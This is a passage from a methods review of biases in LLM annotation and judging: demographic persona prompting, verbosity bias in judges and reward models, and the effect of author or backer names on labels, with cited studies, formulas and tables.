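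The percentages slightly understate how much personas could help, because the total variance includes differences between texts, which no persona could explain. As a share of the disagreement about the same text, the figures are about 4% for offensiveness and about 14% for toxicity. The regression also assumes that an attribute has the same effect on every text, so it would miss a case where religion affected only ratings of jokes about the church.

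Other measurements are similar. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) found that demographics explained about 8% of the variance in labels of sexism in tweets, and that the tweet's content mattered far more. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of annotators in three datasets. Pairs agreed on 63% to 71% of labels overall, and belonging to the same demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

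Hu and Collier found that persona prompting worked better on survey questions when the persona variables predicted people's real answers more closely. A 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on those answers could explain. On labelling tasks, the gains were small and uneven. Adding a profile raised GPT-4's agreement with individual annotators (measured by kappa) from 0.12 to 0.20 for irony but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.40 for toxicity.

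### Does a more detailed profile help?

If one attribute gives little information about a person, several might give more. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested this in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* with five open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models rated toxicity, sentiment, politeness and offensiveness, and identified emotions. The datasets recorded between five and nine attributes of each person, and the researchers tried every combination of them, from 31 profiles for offensiveness to 511 for sentiment. They averaged the results over three wordings of each prompt.

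Agreement on the four rating tasks was measured with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. These are some of the results.

| Model and task | No profile | Selected profile | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, toxicity | 0.276 | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, political affiliation) | 0.271 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 0.157 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion) | 0.240 |
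| Qwen, offensiveness | 0.205 | 0.256 (race) | 0.205 |
| Gemma, offensiveness | 0.248 | 0.152 (age) | 0.175 |
| Llama, politeness | 0.349 | 0.252 (race) | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek, politeness | 0.244 | 0.101 (race) | 0.119 |

When a profile helped, the best one usually had one to three attributes. The full set was never the best, although for Qwen on toxicity it was still much better than no profile. The most extreme results were on the emotion task, where adding age raised Mistral's accuracy from 48% to 61% and adding the person's field of study lowered Gemma's from 73% to 42%.

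The best results overstate what a researcher should expect, because they were selected from dozens or hundreds of profiles scored on the same data. Mistral's kappa on toxicity averaged 0.268 across the eight single-attribute profiles, slightly below its score with no profile. Across all five models, a single attribute raised agreement in 14 of 40 comparisons on toxicity, 5 of 25 on politeness (all from Gemma) and 2 of 25 on offensiveness.

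Adding a profile also changed the task from rating the text to saying how a person with those attributes would rate it. Some of the change in the ratings may come from this new task, regardless of which attributes the profile lists.

### Directional coherence

To explain why some attributes help and others don't, Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested whether the attributes with the most influence on human ratings help most, but none of their 25 tests gave a significant result. They propose that an attribute also needs directional coherence, meaning that the groups within it respond to words in similar ways.

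To measure directional coherence, they trained a simple classifier to predict ratings from the words of a text, with a separate weight for each word in each group. For each attribute, they took the 200 most influential words and calculated the rank correlation between the weights of every pair of groups. Directional coherence is the average of these correlations. It is positive if the same words tend to push the groups' ratings in the same direction, and negative if words that raise one group's ratings tend to lower another's.

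On toxicity, race (+0.25) and LGBTQ status (+0.21) had high coherence, and both appear in several of the best profiles. On sentiment, gender had a coherence of −0.63, and gender profiles brought almost no gain.

Other results in the same study fit this pattern less well. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that significantly helped any model, but its directional coherence was just +0.06. Age had a higher coherence, +0.14, and made most models worse. On toxicity, importance of religion had a coherence of almost exactly zero but gave Gemma its best score. Some tasks have only five attributes, so these few exceptions are enough to make coherence a weak guide to which attributes to include.

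If two groups respond to the same words in the same way, distinguishing them does less to improve a model's labels. A profile that still brings the labels closer to those of the group it names may be improving the model's ratings in general rather than reproducing that group's view.

The researchers also compared which neurons were most active with and without a profile. Adding a profile changed the set of most active neurons more in DeepSeek than in any other model, yet DeepSeek gained the least from profiles overall. A large change in a model's active neurons therefore does not show that its labels have improved.

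### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

Much of the disagreement between individuals is personal, which makes agreement with them a hard test for a model. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) instead compared models with groups. It tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. The data contained 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to 7,210 texts, on a five-point scale from A (for example, not offensive at all) to E (very offensive).

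For each text, they compared the share of a group's members who chose each point with the probability that the model gave to it. Their measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel. On a five-point scale:

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

P₁ is the model's probability for the first point, P₂ its probability for the first two points together, and so on. Q₁ to Q₄ are the same totals for the people. The largest possible distance is 4, so the score is s = 1 − EMD/4, and a perfect match scores 1. The effect of a profile is the change in the score:

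Δs = s with the profile − s without it

Both scores use the ratings of the group named in the profile. Δs is positive if the profile moved the model's labels towards the group's ratings and negative if it moved them away.

One of the Reddit comments complained about religious men telling women what they can do with their bodies. Of the four men who rated it, two chose B and two chose C. These are the running totals for the men and for Llama 70B.

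| | A | A to B | A to C | A to D | EMD | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| Model without a profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.758 |
| Model with "man" profile | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.913 |

The distance without a profile is 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97. With the profile it is 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.35. Δs is therefore 0.913 − 0.758 = +0.155, a clear improvement.

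The four women who rated the comment were more divided, with two choosing A, one C and one E. With a "woman" profile, the model put 84% of its probability on A, and its score rose only from 0.638 to 0.675. Men and women had the same average rating, so comparing averages would have missed the difference between them. Without a profile, the model rated the comment more offensive than either group did. With the "woman" profile, it rated the comment less offensive than the women did.

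### Whose views does the neutral default reflect?

Occhipinti and colleagues found that, across the three tasks, models prompted without a profile gave labels closest to those of White annotators and people with a college degree. The models' labels matched those of men and women about equally well.

Twelve of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and answer as assistants. Most models that researchers use for labelling are of this kind. The other 11 were base models, which had not had this further training. The average gap between the scores for White and Black annotators was 0.047 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.089 for the base models.

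Part of the gap arises because more White people rated each text, and several people's ratings cover more of the scale than one person's, which makes them easier to match. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, and for some base models they reversed. But the racial gap kept its direction in all the instruction-tuned models, and the education gap in all but two, so the direction of the default is better established than its size.

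Which group a model's default labels are closest to also depends on the task. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to White than to Black annotators, and 9 of the 12 were closest to annotators with no more than a high-school education. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model's default labels on a new task will be closest to those of White, college-educated people, though they will probably be closer to some groups' labels than to others'.

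### Who gains and who loses from a profile?

Adding a demographic profile barely changed the instruction-tuned models' average score across all groups, because gains for some groups cancelled out losses for others. Profiles moved the models slightly closer to the ratings of White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, and slightly further from those of Asian people, women, people with a graduate degree and Black people. The largest loss, −0.033, was for Black annotators, whose ratings the models matched less well when told to answer as a Black person than when given no profile.

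Personas worsened the match mostly on offensiveness, where Δs was −0.074 for Black annotators and −0.035 for women and for Asian annotators. Adding a second attribute did not help, and Δs for Black women was −0.087, the largest effect in the study. On politeness, no minority profile made the match worse.

Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as personas helping majority groups and harming minority groups. Their results by race fit that summary, but their results by education fit it less well, because personas brought labels closer to those of people with a high-school education and further from those of people with a graduate degree. When the researchers instead presented the profile as an interview in which the model stated its own demographics, the average effect on instruction-tuned models was negative for all 16 groups, including White people and men.

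Larger models generally matched human ratings better, but a profile did not help them more than it helped smaller models. The correlation between a model's size and its Δs was 0.016.

The losses on offensiveness occur because the profile pushes ratings upward. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' average rating was 0.052 above the overall average, and the "Black" profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's average was only 0.003 above the overall average, but the "woman" profile raised ratings by 0.039. The profile seems to make the models rate as if the group takes offence easily, whether or not it does.

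These figures depend partly on the model's ratings before a profile is added, because a profile can also correct a general tendency to rate everything too high or too low. Subtracting one group's figures from another's removes this general error. The table compares the real differences between groups with the differences that the profiles produced in instruction-tuned models.

| Groups compared | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models | Politeness: people | Politeness: models | Intimacy: people | Intimacy: models |
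|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.029 | −0.048 | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.036 | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 | −0.004 | −0.011 | +0.029 | +0.014 |

The models got the direction of the difference right in six of nine comparisons and came close to its size in two or three. Their labels clearly carry some information about how groups differ. But the models exaggerated the racial difference on offensiveness by half and produced a gender difference where people had almost none. A researcher who used these labels to compare men's and women's reactions to offensive comments would report a difference that came from the model.

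Personas can also agree with each other more than the people they represent do. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had an old model, Llama 2 13B, label tweets about Brexit for hate speech in the roles of the dataset's six annotators. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 among the people and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the personas, depending on the temperature. Six personas from one model do not replace six people if the aim is to capture disagreement between people.

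The problem also appears when models answer surveys. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* that profiles with up to eight attributes did not clearly improve two small models' answers to the World Values Survey overall. Results for most questions changed little, and the distortions fell disproportionately on a few questions and on underrepresented groups.

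### Is instruction tuning responsible?

For eleven of the models in their study, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the base version with the instruction-tuned one. In the base models, a profile improved the match for every gender, race and education group, by 0.014 on average. The uneven effect appeared only after instruction tuning, which makes that training a plausible cause.

Without a profile, base models rated comments as more offensive than people did. Most profiles lowered their ratings, which improved the match whichever group the profile named. Instruction-tuned models' ratings tended to rise, away from the human ratings. This difference doesn't show that base models understand the groups better. On politeness, the models started too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, so raising their ratings improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 politeness profiles moved ratings in the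 direction in which the group differed from the average.

There is also no practical reason to go back to base models. Without any profile, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than the base models, more than five times what the base models gained from a profile.

### Estimating a group's average view

In the results so far, the model answers as a member of a group. A researcher can instead ask it what percentage of the group would find a comment toxic. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Fallback to Frontline* with 120 online comments. At least 50 people from each gender group had said whether they themselves found each comment toxic, and the average of their answers served as the ground truth.

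A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five members of the group. It was more accurate than one person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to it. The advantage comes mostly from the model giving nearly the same estimate each time, whereas people's answers differ a lot.

However, an estimate from only three to five people is imprecise. Suppose that 60% of women find a comment toxic. If a researcher estimates this share from the yes-or-no answers of n women, the typical error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). That is about 28 percentage points for three women and 22 for five. A model with the same accuracy is useful if the alternative is one or two coders, but it can't replace a survey of 50.

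Estimating a group's average well also doesn't require any knowledge of the group. Most of the variation is between comments, so a model that labels comments well will be roughly right about every group. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether estimates captured the difference between men and non-binary people on each comment, and human guessers did significantly better than most models. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's error grew as groups became more specific and was generally higher for less common racial groups. This is a serious limit because researchers find small and specific groups the hardest to recruit.

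Wang and colleagues make the best statistical case for demographic information. They treat each judgement of offensiveness as the sum of a baseline for the text, a shift for the person's demographics and a personal remainder that demographics can't explain. If the remainder has variance σ², the expected squared error for the average judgement of n people is:

expected error = the model's own error + σ²/n

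Suppose that σ², the variance due to personal differences, is 0.20 and that a profile lowers the model's own error from 0.05 to 0.04. For one person, the total error falls from 0.25 to 0.24, an improvement of 4%. For the average of 20 people, it falls from 0.06 to 0.05, an improvement of 17%. The profile removes the same amount of error in both cases, but the percentage is smaller for one person because personal differences make up most of the total.

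Their results with nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, follow this pattern. For individual judgements, accuracy was 58.7% without demographics and at most 58.9% with them. For group averages, the squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230, and for the average of all annotators it fell from 0.191 to 0.128 when the models also reasoned about the demographics.

Profiles may produce part of this gain simply by varying the model's answers, even if the variation doesn't reflect the groups' real views. Without a profile, the model receives the same input for every annotator of a text, so it will mostly give the same yes-or-no answer and the average will be close to 0 or 1. Profiles that varied the answers at random would also move the average towards the middle, where many of the real averages lie.

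As a control, Cai and Zafarani (2026) shuffled demographic profiles among annotators in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*. In the setting where demographics helped most, real profiles raised a trained classifier's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled ones lowered it slightly. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that the classifier ranks a random hateful comment above a random harmless one. At least in that setting, the gain depended on real links between people and their labels.

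Their study also helps explain why prompts do so badly. Adding demographics to a prompt lowered the AUC in five of six comparisons, but adding them improved most models trained on labels from many annotators. Demographics contain some information about people's labels, and a model can learn it more reliably from examples than from the associations it already has with the group. The design that worked best in most of their tests used demographics mainly when the text alone left the label uncertain.

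Reasoning about the profile may also help, though what a model reasons about seems to matter more than how much it reasons. Wang and colleagues found that models given only a profile predicted no shift in the vast majority of cases, whereas models told to consider how the text might affect such a person recovered some of the real differences between groups. The effect was small, and for reactions specific to one text, the models predicted the right direction less than 4 percentage points more often than chance. Amin and colleagues, however, found that switching on a model's general reasoning mode could make its estimates worse, because the model began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people think.

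### When is a persona part of the construct?

It depends on whether the correct label would change if a different group were the subject of the study.

If the question is what share of women over 50 would find an advertisement insulting, the ground truth is what women over 50 say, and agreement with a general panel proves little. The label describes the group's average and can't be assigned to any particular woman. To test a persona, a researcher can collect ratings from a few dozen members of the group and compare them with the model's answers with and without the persona. A third run with the wrong persona shows whether any improvement depends on naming the right group. If the persona doesn't help, the researcher can still use the human ratings to correct the labels. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) takes this approach, and it too found that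 personas often failed for the groups they were supposed to represent.

If the codebook asks whether a post contains a threat of violence, or whether a speech mentions taxes, the correct label is the same whoever reads the text. A demographic persona is then an unwanted influence on the label, just as an investor or activist role would be. Averaging the labels from several personas would not make the result more representative, because there is no range of views to represent.

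Many codebooks use labels such as "offensive" or "toxic" without specifying whose judgment counts, so the labels reflect the model's unstated default. Researchers can fix this by naming the readers in the codebook, for example all adult users of the forum, and recruiting human raters who resemble them. They can then use the raters' labels as ground truth and measure how far the model's default labels differ from it for each group.

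## Do models still reward length that adds nothing?

Besides the persona in the prompt, irrelevant features of the text itself can affect labels. Researchers have studied length the most. A judge with length bias, also called verbosity bias, prefers a long answer to a short one with the same content.

Some models still favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing, but the strength and even the direction of this bias vary from model to model. In tests from 2025, two of five judges clearly preferred longer answers, one probably did, and two showed no clear preference. Among five reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, an old one strongly favoured long answers, while four newer ones gave correct answers lower scores for being long. Nearly all of this evidence comes from grading answers, not from sorting documents into categories.

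### The early evidence

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so an answer with five points now had ten. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version as better in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%). GPT-4, the strongest of the three judges, did so in only 2 (8.7%).

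Length also distorted leaderboards. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first, because people had shown a similar preference for long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, against its own standard answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible.

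To correct for length, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of a win = m + φ × tanh(d / s) + q

Here m is the difference in quality between the two models, and q accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The symbol d is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra sentence matters less than the one before.

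Suppose two models are equally good, so that m and q are 0, and φ is 1. If one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and that model's win rate is about 68%. Setting the length term to 0 gives the estimated win rate for answers of equal length, 50%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. AlpacaEval's ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction was incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by asking for shorter or longer answers.

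### Why is length hard to isolate?

Some of the remaining difference may be justified, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) separated the amount of information in an answer from qualities such as correctness and consistency. Its GPT-4 judge preferred detailed answers to standard ones and standard ones to concise ones. But length alone did not raise an answer's win rate, which fell below 50% when the researchers pasted the same answer three times in a row. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost.

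People often prefer longer answers too. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions from Zheng and colleagues, whether GPT-4 or human experts were judging. A judge that matched the experts perfectly would therefore show the same correlation.

Whether the longer answer is better also depends on the dataset. For *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources and had 21 models compare them on 87 attributes, including verbosity. The reference labels tended to favour the more verbose answer in one dataset, Nectar, and the less verbose answer in another, PPE Best-of-K. A preference for length would therefore raise a judge's accuracy on Nectar and lower it on PPE Best-of-K.

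Cao and colleagues also found that judges mostly detect the same differences but weight them differently. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of the comparisons where both gave a consistent answer. So two judges can agree that one answer is wordier but disagree about whether it is better.

### Expansion and truncation pairs

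Separating a model's preference for length from its preference for content requires changing one without the other. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with two kinds of pairs.

In 50 expansion pairs, a model rewrote a short answer to be longer without adding facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. The expansion score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, with ties counted as zero. In 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut a full answer of about 485 words to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. Different kinds of judges should produce the following results.

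| How the judge decides | Expansion score | Full answer preferred in truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer answer | +1 | 100% |
| Rewards content and ignores padding | 0 | 100% |
| Rewards content and dislikes padding | Below 0 | 100% |
| Picks one of the two at random | About 0 | About 50% |

A test for length bias needs both truncation pairs and expansion pairs. On truncation pairs alone, a judge that favours length looks the same as one that recognises a complete answer, because both choose the full version. Expansion pairs alone can't distinguish a judge that ignores padding from one that chooses at random.

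Soumik ran five judges between April and June 2025, first with a basic prompt, then with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A combined procedure added a rubric with five criteria and showed each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differed, the pair counted as a tie.

| Judge | Expansion score, basic prompt | Expansion score, step-by-step | Expansion score, combined | Full answer preferred, basic prompt |
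|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini Pro favoured the longer answer in a net 22 and 20 of the 50 pairs, respectively. They did not always choose it, so they seem to judge partly by content and to prefer the longer answer when the content is equal. Claude and GPT-4o come closest to rewarding content and ignoring padding.

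Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but its score of −0.12 is a net difference of only 6 pairs. A judge with no preference that never called a tie could easily score anywhere between −0.28 and +0.28 by chance. Gemini Flash's +0.24 is also within that range, though its higher scores with the other two prompts suggest that the preference is real. One of the paper's summary claims, that all five judges preferred the shorter answers, contradicts its own figures. It seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length.

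The expansion pairs are also flawed because in 16 of the 50, the rewritten answer was shorter than the original. A judge that chose the longer text in those pairs was choosing the original, not padding, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a reasonable preference for an answer with no content removed. Soumik also didn't have people judge the expansion pairs, and readers might find some of the elaboration helpful.

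### Formatting had a larger effect than length

Soumik also compared answers in plain prose with versions that added headings, bullet points and bold type to the same content. On the same −1 to +1 scale, the preference for the formatted version was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so they are a weak benchmark, but the gap between them and most of the judges is large.

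Long answers often contain more headings and lists, so a study that compares long and short answers without keeping the formatting constant may measure a preference for bullet points rather than for length.

### Do better prompts remove length bias?

Soumik tested nine prompting procedures, including the basic prompt, and none reduced length bias in every model. The combined procedure raised the expansion score of every judge except Gemini Pro. With step-by-step reasoning alone, GPT-4o went from no clear preference to a score of +0.26.

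The same procedures often improved agreement with human labels. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the combined procedure raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by about 7 points. The rubric alone changed agreement by between −1 and +2 points. No procedure significantly improved agreement for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o.

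One possible reason agreement and length bias rose together is that the people who labelled MT-Bench also favoured longer answers, so a judge with a stronger preference for length might match more of their labels. A researcher who checked only agreement with people would conclude that the new prompt was better and miss the stronger preference for length.

The benefits also depended on the material. In each pair of answers in the LLMBar benchmark, one is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Showing each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts differed lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for Gemini Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama, because a tie is always wrong on this benchmark. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

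Reasoning may help most when the padded answer is wrong. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a model lengthen the worse answer in pairs where the better one could be verified. The small model Qwen3 4B scored 73.9 without its reasoning mode and 83.5 with it. Soumik's expansion pairs contained no mistake to find, so reasoning may have given the judge more chance to find merits in the longer text.

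### Has length bias disappeared in newer judges?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o mini, and 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005.

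Norman and colleagues conclude that length matters much less than it did in 2023, but they warn against generalising, because they used only one rubric and one measure of length. They also switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before they answer.

There are stronger reasons for caution. The judges agreed with the human labels on 79% to 85% of the pairs without a tie. If those labels favour longer answers, as *InspectorRAGet* found, the judges' verdicts should correlate with length even if the judges themselves are unbiased. The correlations are also smaller than chance would usually produce. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, twice the largest value in the study.

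Two of the same models clearly preferred longer answers in Soumik's expansion pairs. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 there but had a correlation of 0.0011 here, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 but had a correlation of 0.0025. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores correlated positively with length, both overall and on each quality they rated. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that length bias has gone. Settling the question would require testing the newest judges on expansion and truncation pairs.

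Such a test should show the model every pair in both orders. Otherwise, a preference for the first answer may look like a preference for the longer one. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, 18.9% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts changed, although the model was almost perfectly consistent when the order stayed the same.

### Reward models can overcorrect

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one, then use its scores to train a chatbot. Unlike a prompted judge, which receives instructions and can compare two answers side by side, a reward model normally scores each answer separately, without instructions to ignore length. Its scores therefore depend heavily on its training data.

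In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer and stay correct. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose version of it (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

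| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long, so its 83.7% score with verbose answers reflected a preference for length rather than mathematical ability. The developers of the four newer models had chosen training data to remove this preference, but Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. AllenAI's model preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one 44% of the time.

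The verbose answers were the work of a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which may have added mistakes or clutter that deserved a lower score. To test the role of length more directly, Fein and colleagues removed it from the reward models' internal calculations. They averaged the activations (the numbers inside the network) for verbose answers and for concise ones, and the difference gave a direction p that represents verbosity. They then subtracted that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

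h′ = h − (p · h) p

The vector p is a unit vector, and p · h measures how far the answer lies in the verbose direction. AllenAI's accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. The newer models' accuracy on concise answers changed by less than 1 point. Much of the effect was therefore due to verbosity. Researchers can apply this correction only to models whose internal activations they can access.

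These results don't show that prompted judges now dislike long answers too. They do show that a correction for length can create a new bias, so it makes sense to test in both directions. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple measure for this:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

A judge that is 90% accurate when the better answer is longer and 60% accurate when it is shorter has a length bias of +30 points. Its overall accuracy would be 87% on a benchmark where the better answer is longer nine times out of ten, and 63% on one where it is shorter nine times out of ten. A high score on a benchmark where the better answer is usually longer is therefore weak evidence about length bias.

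### Do these results apply to labelling documents?

These findings apply most directly when the label is a judgement of quality, such as a score for an essay or a business plan. The model then has to decide whether extra text makes the document better, much as a judge does with answers.

When models sort documents by content, length can reasonably affect the labels. A long speech is more likely to mention taxes than a short one, so it makes sense for more long speeches to receive that label. But padding could also make a label less likely, by hiding a single hostile sentence among twenty harmless ones. None of the studies above padded documents to see whether their categories changed, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

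A researcher can test this by adapting the persona flip test to add irrelevant sentences to each document instead of a role to the prompt. If the share of labels that change is well above the paraphrase floor, length affects the labels, and the net shift shows the direction.

### Making texts the same length

Another way to control for length is to compare only texts that are about equally long. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked models to write 100-word summaries. Hu and colleagues matched each answer they tested with a reference answer of similar length. Neither method alters the original text, but the first discards many texts, and those that remain may not represent the rest. The second requires reference answers of many different lengths.

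Researchers can control for length without dropping any texts by having them rewritten. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used this method to test whether search systems prefer model-written text or just shorter text. The existing model-written versions of its passages were generally shorter than the human originals, so the researchers had a model write a slightly longer paraphrase of each original. With three versions of every passage, they could vary length and source separately.

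The main drawback is that a rewrite may change more than the length. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that models tend to write in a more positive tone, which could even turn an argument against something into one for it. A study of sentiment or persuasion would then measure the rewriting model's style along with the original author's. Shortening can also remove the one sentence that justified a label.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) checked its rewrites by comparing the embeddings of each text, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, before and after rewriting. They overlapped heavily, which suggests that the general meaning survived. But this check is coarse, because removing the word "not" may barely change an embedding and still reverse the correct label. It would be better to have people apply the codebook to both versions of a sample of texts without knowing which is the original. If their labels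 for the two versions differ more often than repeated labels of the same text normally do, the rewriting has changed the content, and a change in the model's labels is not evidence of length bias.

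## Do labels follow prestige, authorship and party names?

A text often reaches the model with a name attached, such as its author, the author's university, a political party or a famous supporter. If the codebook defines the label by the text alone, the name should not affect it, but it often does. The effect ranges from about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale to a shift of 34 percentage points in which of two passages the models choose.

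A name can be evidence about what the researcher wants to measure, so some of these shifts are not errors. For example, a well-known investor's support is evidence about a start-up's prospects, but not about how well its business plan is written.

### One text, several names

In nearly all the experiments on this question, researchers keep the text fixed, change only the name attached to it, and compare the labels. Economists developed this method to study hiring discrimination. They sent employers CVs that differed in the applicant's name.

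Testing for bias by changing only the name works better on models than on employers. An employer who receives the same CV twice will notice, so hiring studies need many different CVs, which vary in quality. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model keeps no memory between separate queries, so researchers can submit the same text thousands of times under different names. Any difference beyond random variation must then come from the name.

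### A famous backer

Camuffo and colleagues returned to their two sustainable clothing businesses and added a sentence to the investor question saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi "backs this model". Kazemi, one of the paper's authors, served as the unknown name. The results for Thiel and Musk, averaged over 20 queries each, were within 0.6 percentage points of each other but differed from Kazemi's by 12.7 and 13.2 points.

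The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person affects the judgement of something unrelated. But the question was which business would succeed, and the backer is relevant to that. A famous investor brings money, contacts and publicity, and has probably looked into the business first. The experiment therefore shows that the name influenced the answer, but not that the influence was a mistake.

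Whether the famous name's effect was a mistake depends on its size. Suppose the name raised the probability of an answer from 0.70 to 0.83, which would raise the odds from 2.3 to 4.9, a factor of about 2.1. That would be the right adjustment if the ratio of famous to unknown backers were about twice as high among successful businesses as among failures. The experiment had no data on that ratio.

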